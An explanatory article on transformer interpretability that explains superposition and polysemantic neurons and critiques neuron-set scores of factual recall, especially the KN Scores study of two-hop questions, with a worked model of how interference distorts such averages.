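# Polysemantic neurons as a source of error in neuron-set scores of factual recall

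## Neurons, features and facts in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After training on a large body of text, it can complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", although the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, want to be able to tell when a model is recalling a fact like this. One method is to average the activations of a small set of neurons tied to the fact and take a high average as a sign of recall. This average is called a neuron-set score. It can be misleading because most neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things.

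### The residual stream and the MLP block

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, and each layer adds to that vector twice. An attention block carries information from one token's position to another, and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers write "feed-forward network") works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites what was there before. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, accordingly define the residual stream as a running sum:

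$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the vector after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of that layer's attention block, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The MLP block of the original transformer multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix $W_{in}$ to get a longer vector, the hidden layer. It then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the hidden layer separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection $W_{out}$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. With ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, the whole block is

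$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\max(0,\; W_{in}x)$$

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, read after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Its value at a given token is its activation. If neuron $j$ has activation $h_j$, the block adds $h_j$ times the $j$-th column of $W_{out}$ to the residual stream, which is the neuron's only influence on the rest of the model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes 14,336 per layer and about 459,000 in the model's 32 layers.

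It matters where in the model activations are read. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which distinguishes those coordinates from all other directions in the space and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that belong to one. The residual stream has no such basis, because one could rotate it and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce a model's handling of subject–verb agreement, the sets they found among hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those among coordinates of the MLP block's output.

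### Gated MLPs

Llama, Mistral and Gemma, families of openly available models on which much of this research runs, have a different MLP block. It goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who tested blocks with three matrices in place of two and got better predictions from several of them. *Prox* (2026), a paper on activation sparsity, describes these gated blocks as having largely superseded the older kind. In the notation of Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the formula is

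$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\big(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{in}\,x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A neuron now has two input vectors, one row of $W_{gate}$ and one row of $W_{in}$, and its activation is the product of a gate value and a linear value. In Llama and Mistral the function $\sigma$ is Swish, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which stays close to ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative $z$. Gemma has a similar function, GELU.

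Nothing keeps the linear value positive, so the activation can be strongly negative. Some invented numbers show the four cases:

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

Broadly, the gate determines whether the neuron is active, and the linear input determines the sign of its activation. When the activation is −5.7, the block subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream, which can affect the prediction as much as adding it. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore write two descriptions for each neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative.

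The signs of gated neurons' activations also complicate averaging across neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both a neuron's linear input vector and its output vector reverses the sign of every activation without changing what the neuron contributes. The sign that a gated neuron's activation takes after training is therefore to some extent arbitrary. As a result, two strongly active neurons can cancel in a mean, and the mean can fall while both neurons contribute more to the correct answer.

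### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The same triple can be worded in different ways. The prompts "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's seat of government is the city of" both give the subject and the relation, and leave the model to produce the object.

Recall here means that the model uses information stored in its weights during training to produce the object or raise its probability. A correct answer does not establish recall, because the model can also copy the object from the prompt. For example, if an earlier sentence mentions Dublin as the Irish capital, the model can repeat the word. Shilov and colleagues found a group of seven neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that supports this kind of copying. The model completed a passage about malware by repeating the name of a file mentioned earlier,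 with a probability that rounds to 1. When the seven neurons were set to zero, it produced the generic word "location" instead.

One reason to look for facts among MLP neurons comes from an account of recall in which an early step, called enrichment, adds information associated with the subject at the subject's position. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of MLP neurons in 12 models and found that many neurons in the early and middle layers add to the residual stream roughly the same direction that activates them. They argue that these neurons do much of the enriching, and give a neuron that goes from *Ireland* to *Dublin* as a hypothetical example. They classify neurons by the geometry of their weights, which makes a role in recall plausible but doesn't show which facts, if any, a given neuron helps recall.

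### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first is any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second is any property that humans understand, but a network may well represent properties that nobody has yet understood. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use this third definition, though they admit that it is slightly circular. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

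Most features can't be read directly off single neurons, because their directions don't run along a neuron's axis. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a research note on the Alignment Forum, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, collects evidence of how common such neurons are. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 percent, accounted for more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation. The other 98 percent of neurons are not necessarily all polysemantic, since an explanation can also fail because GPT-4 missed a single coherent pattern or because there was no pattern to find.

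More recently, Avrahamy and colleagues studied neurons through their weights. They took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Gemma-2-2B-it and split each neuron's gate vector into many component directions. For an input that strongly activated the neuron, removing the component most aligned with that input drove the activation towards zero, whereas removing another component left it almost unchanged. Some of this difference is expected because the component was selected for its alignment with the input, but the result is still consistent with a single neuron activating for separable reasons.

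The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. They trained one network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, because overlap causes little interference between features that rarely occur together.

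Three features in two dimensions are enough to see what this does to neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the colours red, green and blue and place their directions 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. Treat the two coordinates as two neurons:

| Feature present at full strength | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
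|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three colours and neuron 2 to two of them. With any arrangement of the directions, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature, because there are three features and only two neurons, and each feature has to affect at least one neuron. Suppose that neuron 1's activation is 0.5. Red may be present alone at half strength, or red and green may both be present at full strength (1 − 0.5). Only neuron 2's activation distinguishes these cases. The part of a measured activation that comes from features other than the one of interest is called interference. If red is the feature of interest, green contributes −0.5 of interference in the second case.

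Even reading both neurons together does not always show which colours are present. A dark red (only one third red) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) land on exactly the same point. White, which is all three colours at full strength, cancels to zero and so gives the same reading as black. If no more than two colours are ever present at once, each point in the plane has only one reading. Superposition depends on this sort of sparsity. It is uncertain how far the toy results carry over to language models, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

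### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The two are easily confused because superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a simple example. It starts with two features in two dimensions, each on its own neuron, and rotates both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so no information is lost and rotating them back recovers one feature per neuron.

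Training can produce shared neurons even where there is room to spare. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random initialization can leave some features sharing a neuron although neurons outnumber features. The computation itself may also call for mixtures. The Alignment Forum note considers a small network that has to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. One natural way uses the identity

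$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

and a neuron that helps to compute the first square will be active when either $x$ or $y$ is large. To someone testing one input at a time it looks polysemantic, though it tracks a single quantity, $x+y$. Cammarata has gone further and proposed, as Shilov and colleagues report, that much apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from generalization across related patterns.

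The Alignment Forum note acknowledges that it has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial share of observed polysemanticity. The cause affects the remedy, because a rotation can separate features whose directions are at right angles but cannot give each feature its own axis when there are more features than axes. The cause matters less for the neuron-set score, which uses the neurons without any rotation, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated features can cause errors in the score either way.

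### Learned features and groups of neurons

Researchers do not know a trained network's feature directions in advance, so they estimate them, commonly with one of two kinds of auxiliary network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each learned feature will correspond to one property of the input, so that its value can replace a neuron's activation in a measurement. A transcoder also has a larger set of sparsely active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore approximate the block's computation, whereas an SAE's features describe the activations at one point in the model.

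Small sets of ordinary neurons may still be useful. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together across many prompts, and found a group of six that favours words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Setting these six to zero changed the model's predictions drastically on most of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", while setting six random neurons to zero did almost nothing. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, the six plus four that matter on a large share of all prompts, largely preserved the predictions. This is strong evidence that a handful of neurons can carry a behaviour, but the behaviour is a rule of grammar and the evidence comes from interventions on the neurons. A neuron-set score involves no intervention and infers recall from the size of the activations.

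Suppose a set of neurons chosen for the triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin) is more active on one prompt than on another. The model may be recalling the fact, or the neurons may be responding to something else in the prompt.

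## How a neuron-set score is computed and used

To score the recall of (Ireland, capital, Dublin), a researcher uses prompts that ask for the Irish capital to select neurons, then averages those neurons' activations on a new prompt. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced most of the selection procedure. The paper calls the neurons that its attribution method rates as contributing most to the correct answer "knowledge neurons", though the name doesn't show that they store the fact. The paper used BERT, an early and fairly small transformer that fills in blanks in text. The paper's set for the Irish capital has only two neurons, both in upper layers.

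### Phrasing the question

The procedure starts with several wordings of the same question. Dai and colleagues assumed that neurons expressing the fact contribute under every wording, whereas the contributions of neurons that respond to syntax or particular words vary between wordings. They used expert-written templates, an average of 8.63 per relation. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), which studies questions that combine two facts, used wordings written by ChatGPT. This is quicker and works for relations without expert templates, but someone should check that the wordings really differ.

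All the wordings, however diverse, mention Ireland and have a city as the answer. A neuron that responds to Ireland in general, or to any request for a capital, can contribute to the answer "Dublin" under every wording, so comparing wordings won't remove it from the set.

### Attributing the answer to neurons

The researcher next estimates how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer under each wording. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a model's output among its parts. Let $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on the prompt $x$, and let $P_x(v)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets that activation to $v$. The attribution is

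$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\overline{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

The derivative measures how quickly the probability changes with the activation. Its value at the neuron's actual activation alone can be misleading, because small changes in activation may barely affect the probability once it is close to 1. The integral therefore covers the range from zero to the actual activation. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by a sum over 20 equally spaced points.

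If only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P_x(\overline{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$, the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero. For example, if the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's attribution is 0.08. Ablating the neuron directly would give the same number without gradients, but a single run with gradients gives the derivatives for many neurons at once. BERT has 36,864 neurons, so treating each one separately, with 20 points and nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million runs per fact. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. In that case, a neuron's attribution also depends on how the others change and only approximates the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

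Dai and colleagues used a much simpler method as their baseline, ranking neurons by activation. Setting the neurons selected by integrated gradients to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 percent on average, compared with 1.47 percent for neurons selected by activation. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17 percent for the integrated-gradients neurons and lowered it by 1.27 percent for the baseline neurons. A large activation is therefore poor evidence that a neuron contributes to the answer. The finished score still consists only of activations, because the gradients are used just to choose the neurons.

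Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, used a third measure for questions that chain several facts. If $v$ is what a neuron adds to the residual stream and $h$ is the stream without it, the neuron's importance for the answer token $w$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

where the model's output matrix turns each vector directly into probabilities. This requires no gradients, and *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its own method of this static kind outperformed seven others on three metrics. The disadvantage is that the measure captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. It misses what both papers call query neurons, which matter because they activate other neurons in later layers. That is a serious omission for a chained question, where an intermediate fact may affect the answer only through such later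 neurons.

One can also select neurons without reference to a particular answer. *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared how often each neuron is active when a model relies on its internal knowledge and when it relies on documents in the prompt. A neuron counts as specific to one source of knowledge if it is often active when the model relies on that source and rarely active when it relies on the other. This method suits studies that compare a model's use of memory and context, but it can't identify the neurons for a single fact.

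### Choosing how many neurons to keep

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose attribution exceeded 0.2 times the largest attribution on the same prompt. Suppose the four largest attributions are 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.015. The threshold is then 0.02, and three neurons pass. If the largest were 0.30, the threshold would be 0.06, and only that neuron would pass, although the others contribute as much as before. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a study of models that search for documents, set the threshold at 0.1 times the largest attribution. Keeping a fixed number of neurons per prompt makes the sets equal in size but includes weak neurons when only a few matter.

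The researcher then keeps the neurons that pass the threshold on a large enough share of the wordings. Dai and colleagues started with a cutoff of more than 70 percent. For each relation, they raised or lowered this percentage in steps of five points until the average set had between two and five neurons. The overall average was 4.13 neurons per fact. Since they tuned the procedure to produce sets of about this size, the average does not measure how many neurons BERT needs for a fact.

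With integrated gradients, the sets for two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, about 30 percent of a set, and the sets for two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Ranking by activation gave sets of 3.96 neurons, with overlaps of 2.85 and 1.92 respectively. Integrated gradients therefore picked out much more specific neurons, though the overlap within relations suggests that some respond to a relation, such as capitals in general, rather than to one fact. The low overlap between relations may not carry over to other models and settings, as *Darkness Visible* (2026) found the same neurons recurring across diverse facts when it took the 20 highest attributions per prompt.

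### Reading and averaging the activations

With the set $K$ fixed, the score on a new prompt $x$ is

$$S(x,t) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j \in K} h_j(x,t)$$

where $h_j(x,t)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token position $t$. The choice of $t$ matters because a neuron has a separate activation at every token. Dai and colleagues read the activations at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. The corresponding position in a model that writes from left to right is the last token of the prompt. An average over all positions would dilute a brief response and depend on the length of the prompt. Reading at the subject would be closer to the enrichment step, but enrichment may bring in many facts that the question doesn't call for.

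In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation must be read as the product of its gate value and its linear value. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured this product at the input to the down-projection. They also multiplied each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, because a neuron with a long output vector changes the residual stream more than an equally active neuron with a short one.

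Averaging, unlike summing, makes sets of different sizes comparable. But a neuron whose activations vary widely can dominate the mean, so a score based on 20 neurons may mostly reflect two of them. Standardizing each neuron on a separate collection of text would reduce this problem. *LLM Microscope* (2025) does this for the coordinates of the hidden states that it feeds to a classifier. The paper also uses the Parametric Knowledge Score, which does not require selecting neurons. This score measures how much each MLP block contributes by converting the residual stream before and after the block into probabilities over the vocabulary. It therefore leaves out no neurons, but it covers everything the block does, not only the recall of one fact.

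Dai and colleagues found that the neurons' average activation was higher on texts expressing the fact than on other texts about the same subject. This is the main reason to think the score may work on texts other than the prompts used to select the neurons.

### KN Scores and two-hop questions

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* named this average KN Scores and applied it to two-hop questions, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" Answering this step by step requires recalling two facts, (Holden Caprice, manufacturer, General Motors) and (General Motors, chairperson, Mary Barra). A model might instead take a shortcut, such as a learned association between the car and Barra. The final answer doesn't show which route the model took, so a reliable measure of recall for each fact would be useful.

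The researchers built a dataset called TFRKN (Two-hop Factual Reasoning for Knowledge Neurons), with 4,550 two-hop questions covering 213 combinations of relations. They started from the 500 most viewed entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For the experiments they kept 1,072 items whose individual facts Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B could all recall, so a wrong answer to a two-hop question can't be due to a fact missing from the model.

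They selected neurons on the single-hop questions, using integrated gradients with 20 steps and averaging the attributions over the answer's tokens. Their description of the next step is inconsistent. The formula keeps only neurons common to all wordings, but the experimental details give a shared percentage of 0.2. If the 0.2 figure is right, a neuron could enter the set after passing the threshold on two wordings out of five, which is far more permissive than the 70 percent Dai and colleagues started with. The set for (France, capital, Paris) has 26 neurons. The researchers do not give the attribution threshold.

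The score itself is

$$\text{KN Score} = \frac{1}{|\omega|}\sum_{i \in \omega} \text{SiLU}(HW_1)[i]$$

where $\omega$ is the set of neurons, $H$ is the input to the MLP block, and SiLU is another name for Swish. This describes an MLP without a gate, although all three models have gated ones. Taken literally, the formula gives the gate value and leaves out the linear value. Activations of 5.7 and −5.7 can come from the same gate value of 2.9, so the score would be the same whether the neuron adds its output vector or subtracts it. The appendix, which speaks only of the "representation" of a neuron, doesn't settle whether the researchers read the gate value or the product. Anyone repeating the study would have to check the code, and would also have to find out at which token position they took the readings, since the paper leaves that open too.

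The study explicitly assumes that the model recalls a fact through the same neurons in every context. Without this assumption, a lower score on a two-hop question could mean that the model recalls the fact through other neurons. Arora and colleagues avoided the assumption when they studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They looked for important neurons on the two-hop questions themselves and then scaled the activations of groups of neurons to test their effect on the answer.

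The researchers compared scores on single-hop questions with scores on two-hop questions under three conditions. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, zero-shot chain of thought, the instruction "Let's think step by step" preceded the question. In the third, few-shot chain of thought, the prompt contained examples with written-out reasoning.

| Model and fact | Single-hop score | Two-hop, direct | Two-hop, zero-shot | Two-hop, few-shot |
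|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first fact | 2.44 | −10.84% | +11.56% | +17.36% |
| Mistral-7B, second fact | 2.61 | −11.77% | −8.48% | +2.42% |
| LLaMA2-7B, first fact | 2.01 | −13.18% | −2.49% | +1.32% |
| LLaMA2-7B, second fact | 1.89 | −8.18% | −8.30% | +2.46% |
| LLaMA3-8B, first fact | 1.70 | −10.79% | +11.19% | +13.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B, second fact | 1.72 | −8.96% | +6.24% | +7.31% |

The percentages are changes from the single-hop score. The researchers concluded that models recall facts less when they answer a two-hop question directly, and that chain of thought strengthens recall. The score fell for every fact when models answered directly and rose for every fact when they used chain of thought.

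### Other reasons for the score to change

These drops are weaker evidence than they appear, because the single-hop baseline uses the same kind of question that was used to select the neurons, and apparently the very same questions. Attribution includes the neuron's activation as a factor, so the procedure favours neurons that are especially active on those prompts. The average should therefore be somewhat lower on almost any other prompt, even if recall is unchanged. A baseline from single-hop wordings not used in the selection would show how much of the 8 to 13 percent drop is due to this effect.

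For chain of thought, how to interpret a higher score depends largely on when the researchers recorded activations. In their example of a few-shot prompt, the written reasoning states each single fact in turn. If they recorded activations while the model wrote such steps, the score may have risen only because the model was completing single-hop sentences much like those used to select the neurons. If they recorded them at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, the rise must come from the instruction or the worked examples.

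Chain of thought also changes the activity of neurons in general. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) counted active neurons in LLaMA3.1-70B as it generated answers to AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and found about 790,000 with chain of thought and 820,000 with standard prompts. This fall of roughly 4 percent doesn't explain the rises in KN Scores, and a count of active neurons doesn't measure average activation. But it does mean that a change in a few selected neurons should be compared with the change in other neurons on the same prompts. The KN Scores study used random neurons as a control for its interventions but not for its scores.

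The researchers' tests with added context are another reason for caution. They inserted the sentence "Carl Sagan works at Cornell University" before a question about where the author of *Middlemarch* died. Unrelated sentences like this sometimes raised the score, notably for the first fact in LLaMA2-7B. The researchers suggested that a distraction may stimulate the model to retrieve more facts. It seems at least as likely that some of the selected neurons respond to something in the added sentence, or to any preceding sentence.

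Adding a false statement about one of the two facts, such as "George Eliot died in the city of Atlanta", produced the highest scores for that fact. The researchers concluded that models become more confident in what they know when the prompt contradicts it. But the false statement also repeats the subject and relation of the true fact, so a neuron that responds to George Eliot, or to places of death, would become more active whether or not the model recalled that she died in London.

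For each two-hop question that a model answered correctly, the researchers compared the two KN Scores with a threshold derived from single-hop questions. They counted the answer as a "shortcut" if either score fell below the threshold. Shortcuts made up 44.25 percent of Mistral-7B's correct direct answers, 39.49 percent of LLaMA2-7B's and 28.11 percent of LLaMA3-8B's. With few-shot chain of thought, the rates were 8.77, 10.98 and 2.35 percent, respectively. These rates don't independently confirm the scores, since anything that shifts the scores also moves answers across the threshold. The researchers do not report the threshold's value, so readers can't judge how sensitive the rates are.

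### Interventions on the selected neurons

The best reply to these doubts comes from the study's interventions. The researchers set the selected neurons to zero on two-hop questions that the model had answered correctly, and multiplied their activations by a constant on questions that it had answered wrongly. They did the same to an equal number of random neurons. These are the results for direct answers, when they intervened on the neurons of both facts:

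| Model | Correct answers turned wrong: selected | Correct answers turned wrong: random | Wrong answers corrected: selected | Wrong answers corrected: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.29% | 9.02% | 31.05% | 2.74% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 63.85% | 25.54% | 34.97% | 17.79% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 91.61% | 3.65% | 38.05% | 0.88% |

The differences are very large for Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, so neurons selected on single-hop questions clearly matter when these models answer two-hop questions. This gives some support to the assumption of shared neurons. The LLaMA2-7B result is harder to interpret because suppressing random neurons made a quarter of the model's correct answers wrong, which is surprising if each set contains only a few dozen neurons out of hundreds of thousands. Either the random sets included unusually influential neurons, or the model's answers are easy to disturb. Suppressing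 the selected neurons still had a much larger effect, but part of that effect may be the same kind of disturbance.

A further problem is that the researchers selected the neurons for the second fact because they raise the probability of "Mary Barra", which is also the answer to the two-hop question. Suppressing them should therefore damage the answer even if the model reached it by a shortcut. The neurons for the first fact provide a better test because their object, General Motors, is not the final answer. Suppressing only these neurons turned 32.28 percent of correct answers wrong in Mistral-7B and 38.07 percent in each of the LLaMA models. These rates are well above the random results for Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and moderately above them for LLaMA2-7B. Amplifying the same neurons in LLaMA2-7B corrected 19.58 percent of wrong answers, only slightly more than the 17.79 percent for random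 neurons, but the random set was larger because it was sized to match the neurons of both facts.

The same considerations weaken the study's claim that failures of recall cause more than a third of reasoning errors. The claim is based on the share of errors that amplification corrected, which averaged 34.7 percent across the three models. Subtracting the share corrected by amplifying random neurons leaves 27.6 percent, and some of the remaining corrections may have occurred because the amplified neurons promote the right name directly.

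The researchers also tested whether the score merely follows the predicted word. They wrote sentences that end in "Paris" without calling for the capital of France, checked that the models predicted "Paris", and averaged the 26 neurons for (France, capital, Paris). "The capital of France is" and "The capital city of France is" scored higher than the other sentences. This is an appropriate control, and the result counts against that explanation, but it covers only one fact. The two high-scoring prompts also have nearly the same wording, so the neurons may respond to "capital" and "France" together without the model recalling anything.

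### Later uses

*SCoNE* (2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives documents along with the question. It measured the mean activation of each of five selected neurons at the last input position when the model received two useful documents, one useful document and one distractor, or two distractors. For four of the five neurons, the mean in the mixed condition lay between the other two, and the paper concludes that these neurons track the supporting evidence. But a neuron that responds to a topic or phrase common in the useful documents would show the same ordering.

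Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of setting the most important 1 percent of neurons to zero. This reduced accuracy on related questions by over 90 percent in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, whereas setting a random 1 percent to zero reduced it by 9.47 and 8.19 percent, respectively. As in the KN Scores study, this supports the selection of the neurons but doesn't validate their average activation as a measure of recall.

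Vaddi and Vaddi replaced the average with a classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a model's answer would be wrong. The classifier learns a weight for each neuron and leaves most neurons out. They trained and tested it on six kinds of question in five models, and measured success by the probability that it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.783 on the kind of question used for training, but fell to 0.563 on other kinds. Predicting errors is a different task from measuring the recall of one fact, but the drop shows how much the meaning of a neuron reading can depend on the prompts used to select the neurons.

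## How superposition adds unrelated features to the score

If a neuron responds to several features, all of them affect any score that includes the neuron. A simple model of how features combine shows how large this effect can be and which part of it remains no matter how many neurons a researcher averages.

### The score as a weighted sum of features

Leave out the nonlinearity for now, and suppose that the activation of neuron $i$ is

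$$h_i = \sum_j w_{ij} f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the prompt and $w_{ij}$ is the neuron's weight for that feature. A polysemantic neuron has sizeable weights for several unrelated features. The mean over a set of $n$ neurons is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h_i = \sum_j \bar{w}_j f_j, \qquad \bar{w}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{ij}$$

The score is therefore a weighted sum of all the features on the prompt, each with its average weight over the set. Let $t$ be the feature that is active when the model recalls the fact. Separating it from the rest gives

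$$S = \underbrace{\bar{w}_t f_t}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq t} \bar{w}_j f_j}_{\text{interference}}$$

Shi and colleagues divide any linear readout in the same way, with a third term for whatever the features don't explain. A neuron-set score is an unusually crude linear readout because it weights every selected neuron equally and every other neuron at zero.

Now suppose that the weights for unrelated features are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and that $k$ unrelated features are active at strength 1. Averaging over the neurons gives each $\bar{w}_j$ a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The sum of $k$ such terms has standard deviation

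$$s\sqrt{k/n}$$

In this example, the fact has a weight of 0.5, $s = 0.3$ and $k = 50$. The last column below compares a prompt on which the model recalls the fact with one on which it doesn't. It assumes that interference is normally distributed and that each prompt has a different set of 50 unrelated features.

| Neurons in the set | Signal | Standard deviation of interference | Chance that the prompt with recall scores lower |
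|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 37% |
| 26 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 5% |

Four neurons is about the average size of the sets that Dai and colleagues found in BERT, and 26 is the size of the set for the French capital in the KN Scores study. The weights and the number of active features are invented, so the table illustrates the formula and doesn't estimate the error in either study. The table also overstates the chance of a wrong ordering for similar prompts. If the two prompts shared 40 of their 50 unrelated features, the interference from those 40 would cancel, and the chance of a wrong ordering with four neurons would fall from 37 to 23 percent.

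### Features that the selected neurons share

Averaging reduces interference only to the extent that the weights vary independently across neurons. The selection procedure makes independence unlikely because it tends to pick several neurons that respond to Ireland in general or to any request for a capital.

Suppose the selected neurons have an average weight of 0.4 for the feature "request for a capital". This feature adds 0.4 to the score regardless of how many neurons are in the set. "The capital of France is" would have an expected score of 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the question about Ireland. The gap is still 0.5, but someone who saw only the French score might conclude that the model was recalling something about Dublin.

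Weak similarities spread over many features can do as much damage. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two neurons' weights for unrelated features, the standard deviation of the interference becomes

$$s\sqrt{k\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and the other numbers as before, this is 0.70 for 100 neurons. Adding more neurons can't bring it below 0.67, which is larger than the signal.

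### The effect of the nonlinearity

A neuron-set score uses activations after the nonlinearity. With ReLU, $h_i = \max(0, z_i)$, where $z_i$ is now the weighted sum of features. Negative interference disappears but positive interference remains, so interference with a mean of zero adds a positive amount to the average activation. If $z_i$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected activation is

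$$E[h_i] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. For one neuron in the example, $\sigma = 0.3\sqrt{50} \approx 2.12$. Without the fact, $\mu = 0$ and the expected activation is about 0.85. With the fact, $\mu = 0.5$ and it is about 1.12. Recall therefore raises the expected score by only 0.27, on top of a baseline three times as large. A larger set estimates both averages more precisely but leaves them where they are.

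The baseline also depends on $k$, the number of unrelated features active in the prompt. Without the fact, the expected activation is $s\sqrt{k/2\pi}$, so raising $k$ from 50 to about 88 raises it from 0.85 to 1.12, the same increase that recall produces. If the model recalls the fact on both of two prompts but the second has 37 unrelated active features instead of 50, the second has an expected score 10 percent lower. KN Scores fell by 8 to 13 percent when models answered two-hop questions directly, and a drop of that size can occur without any change in recall.

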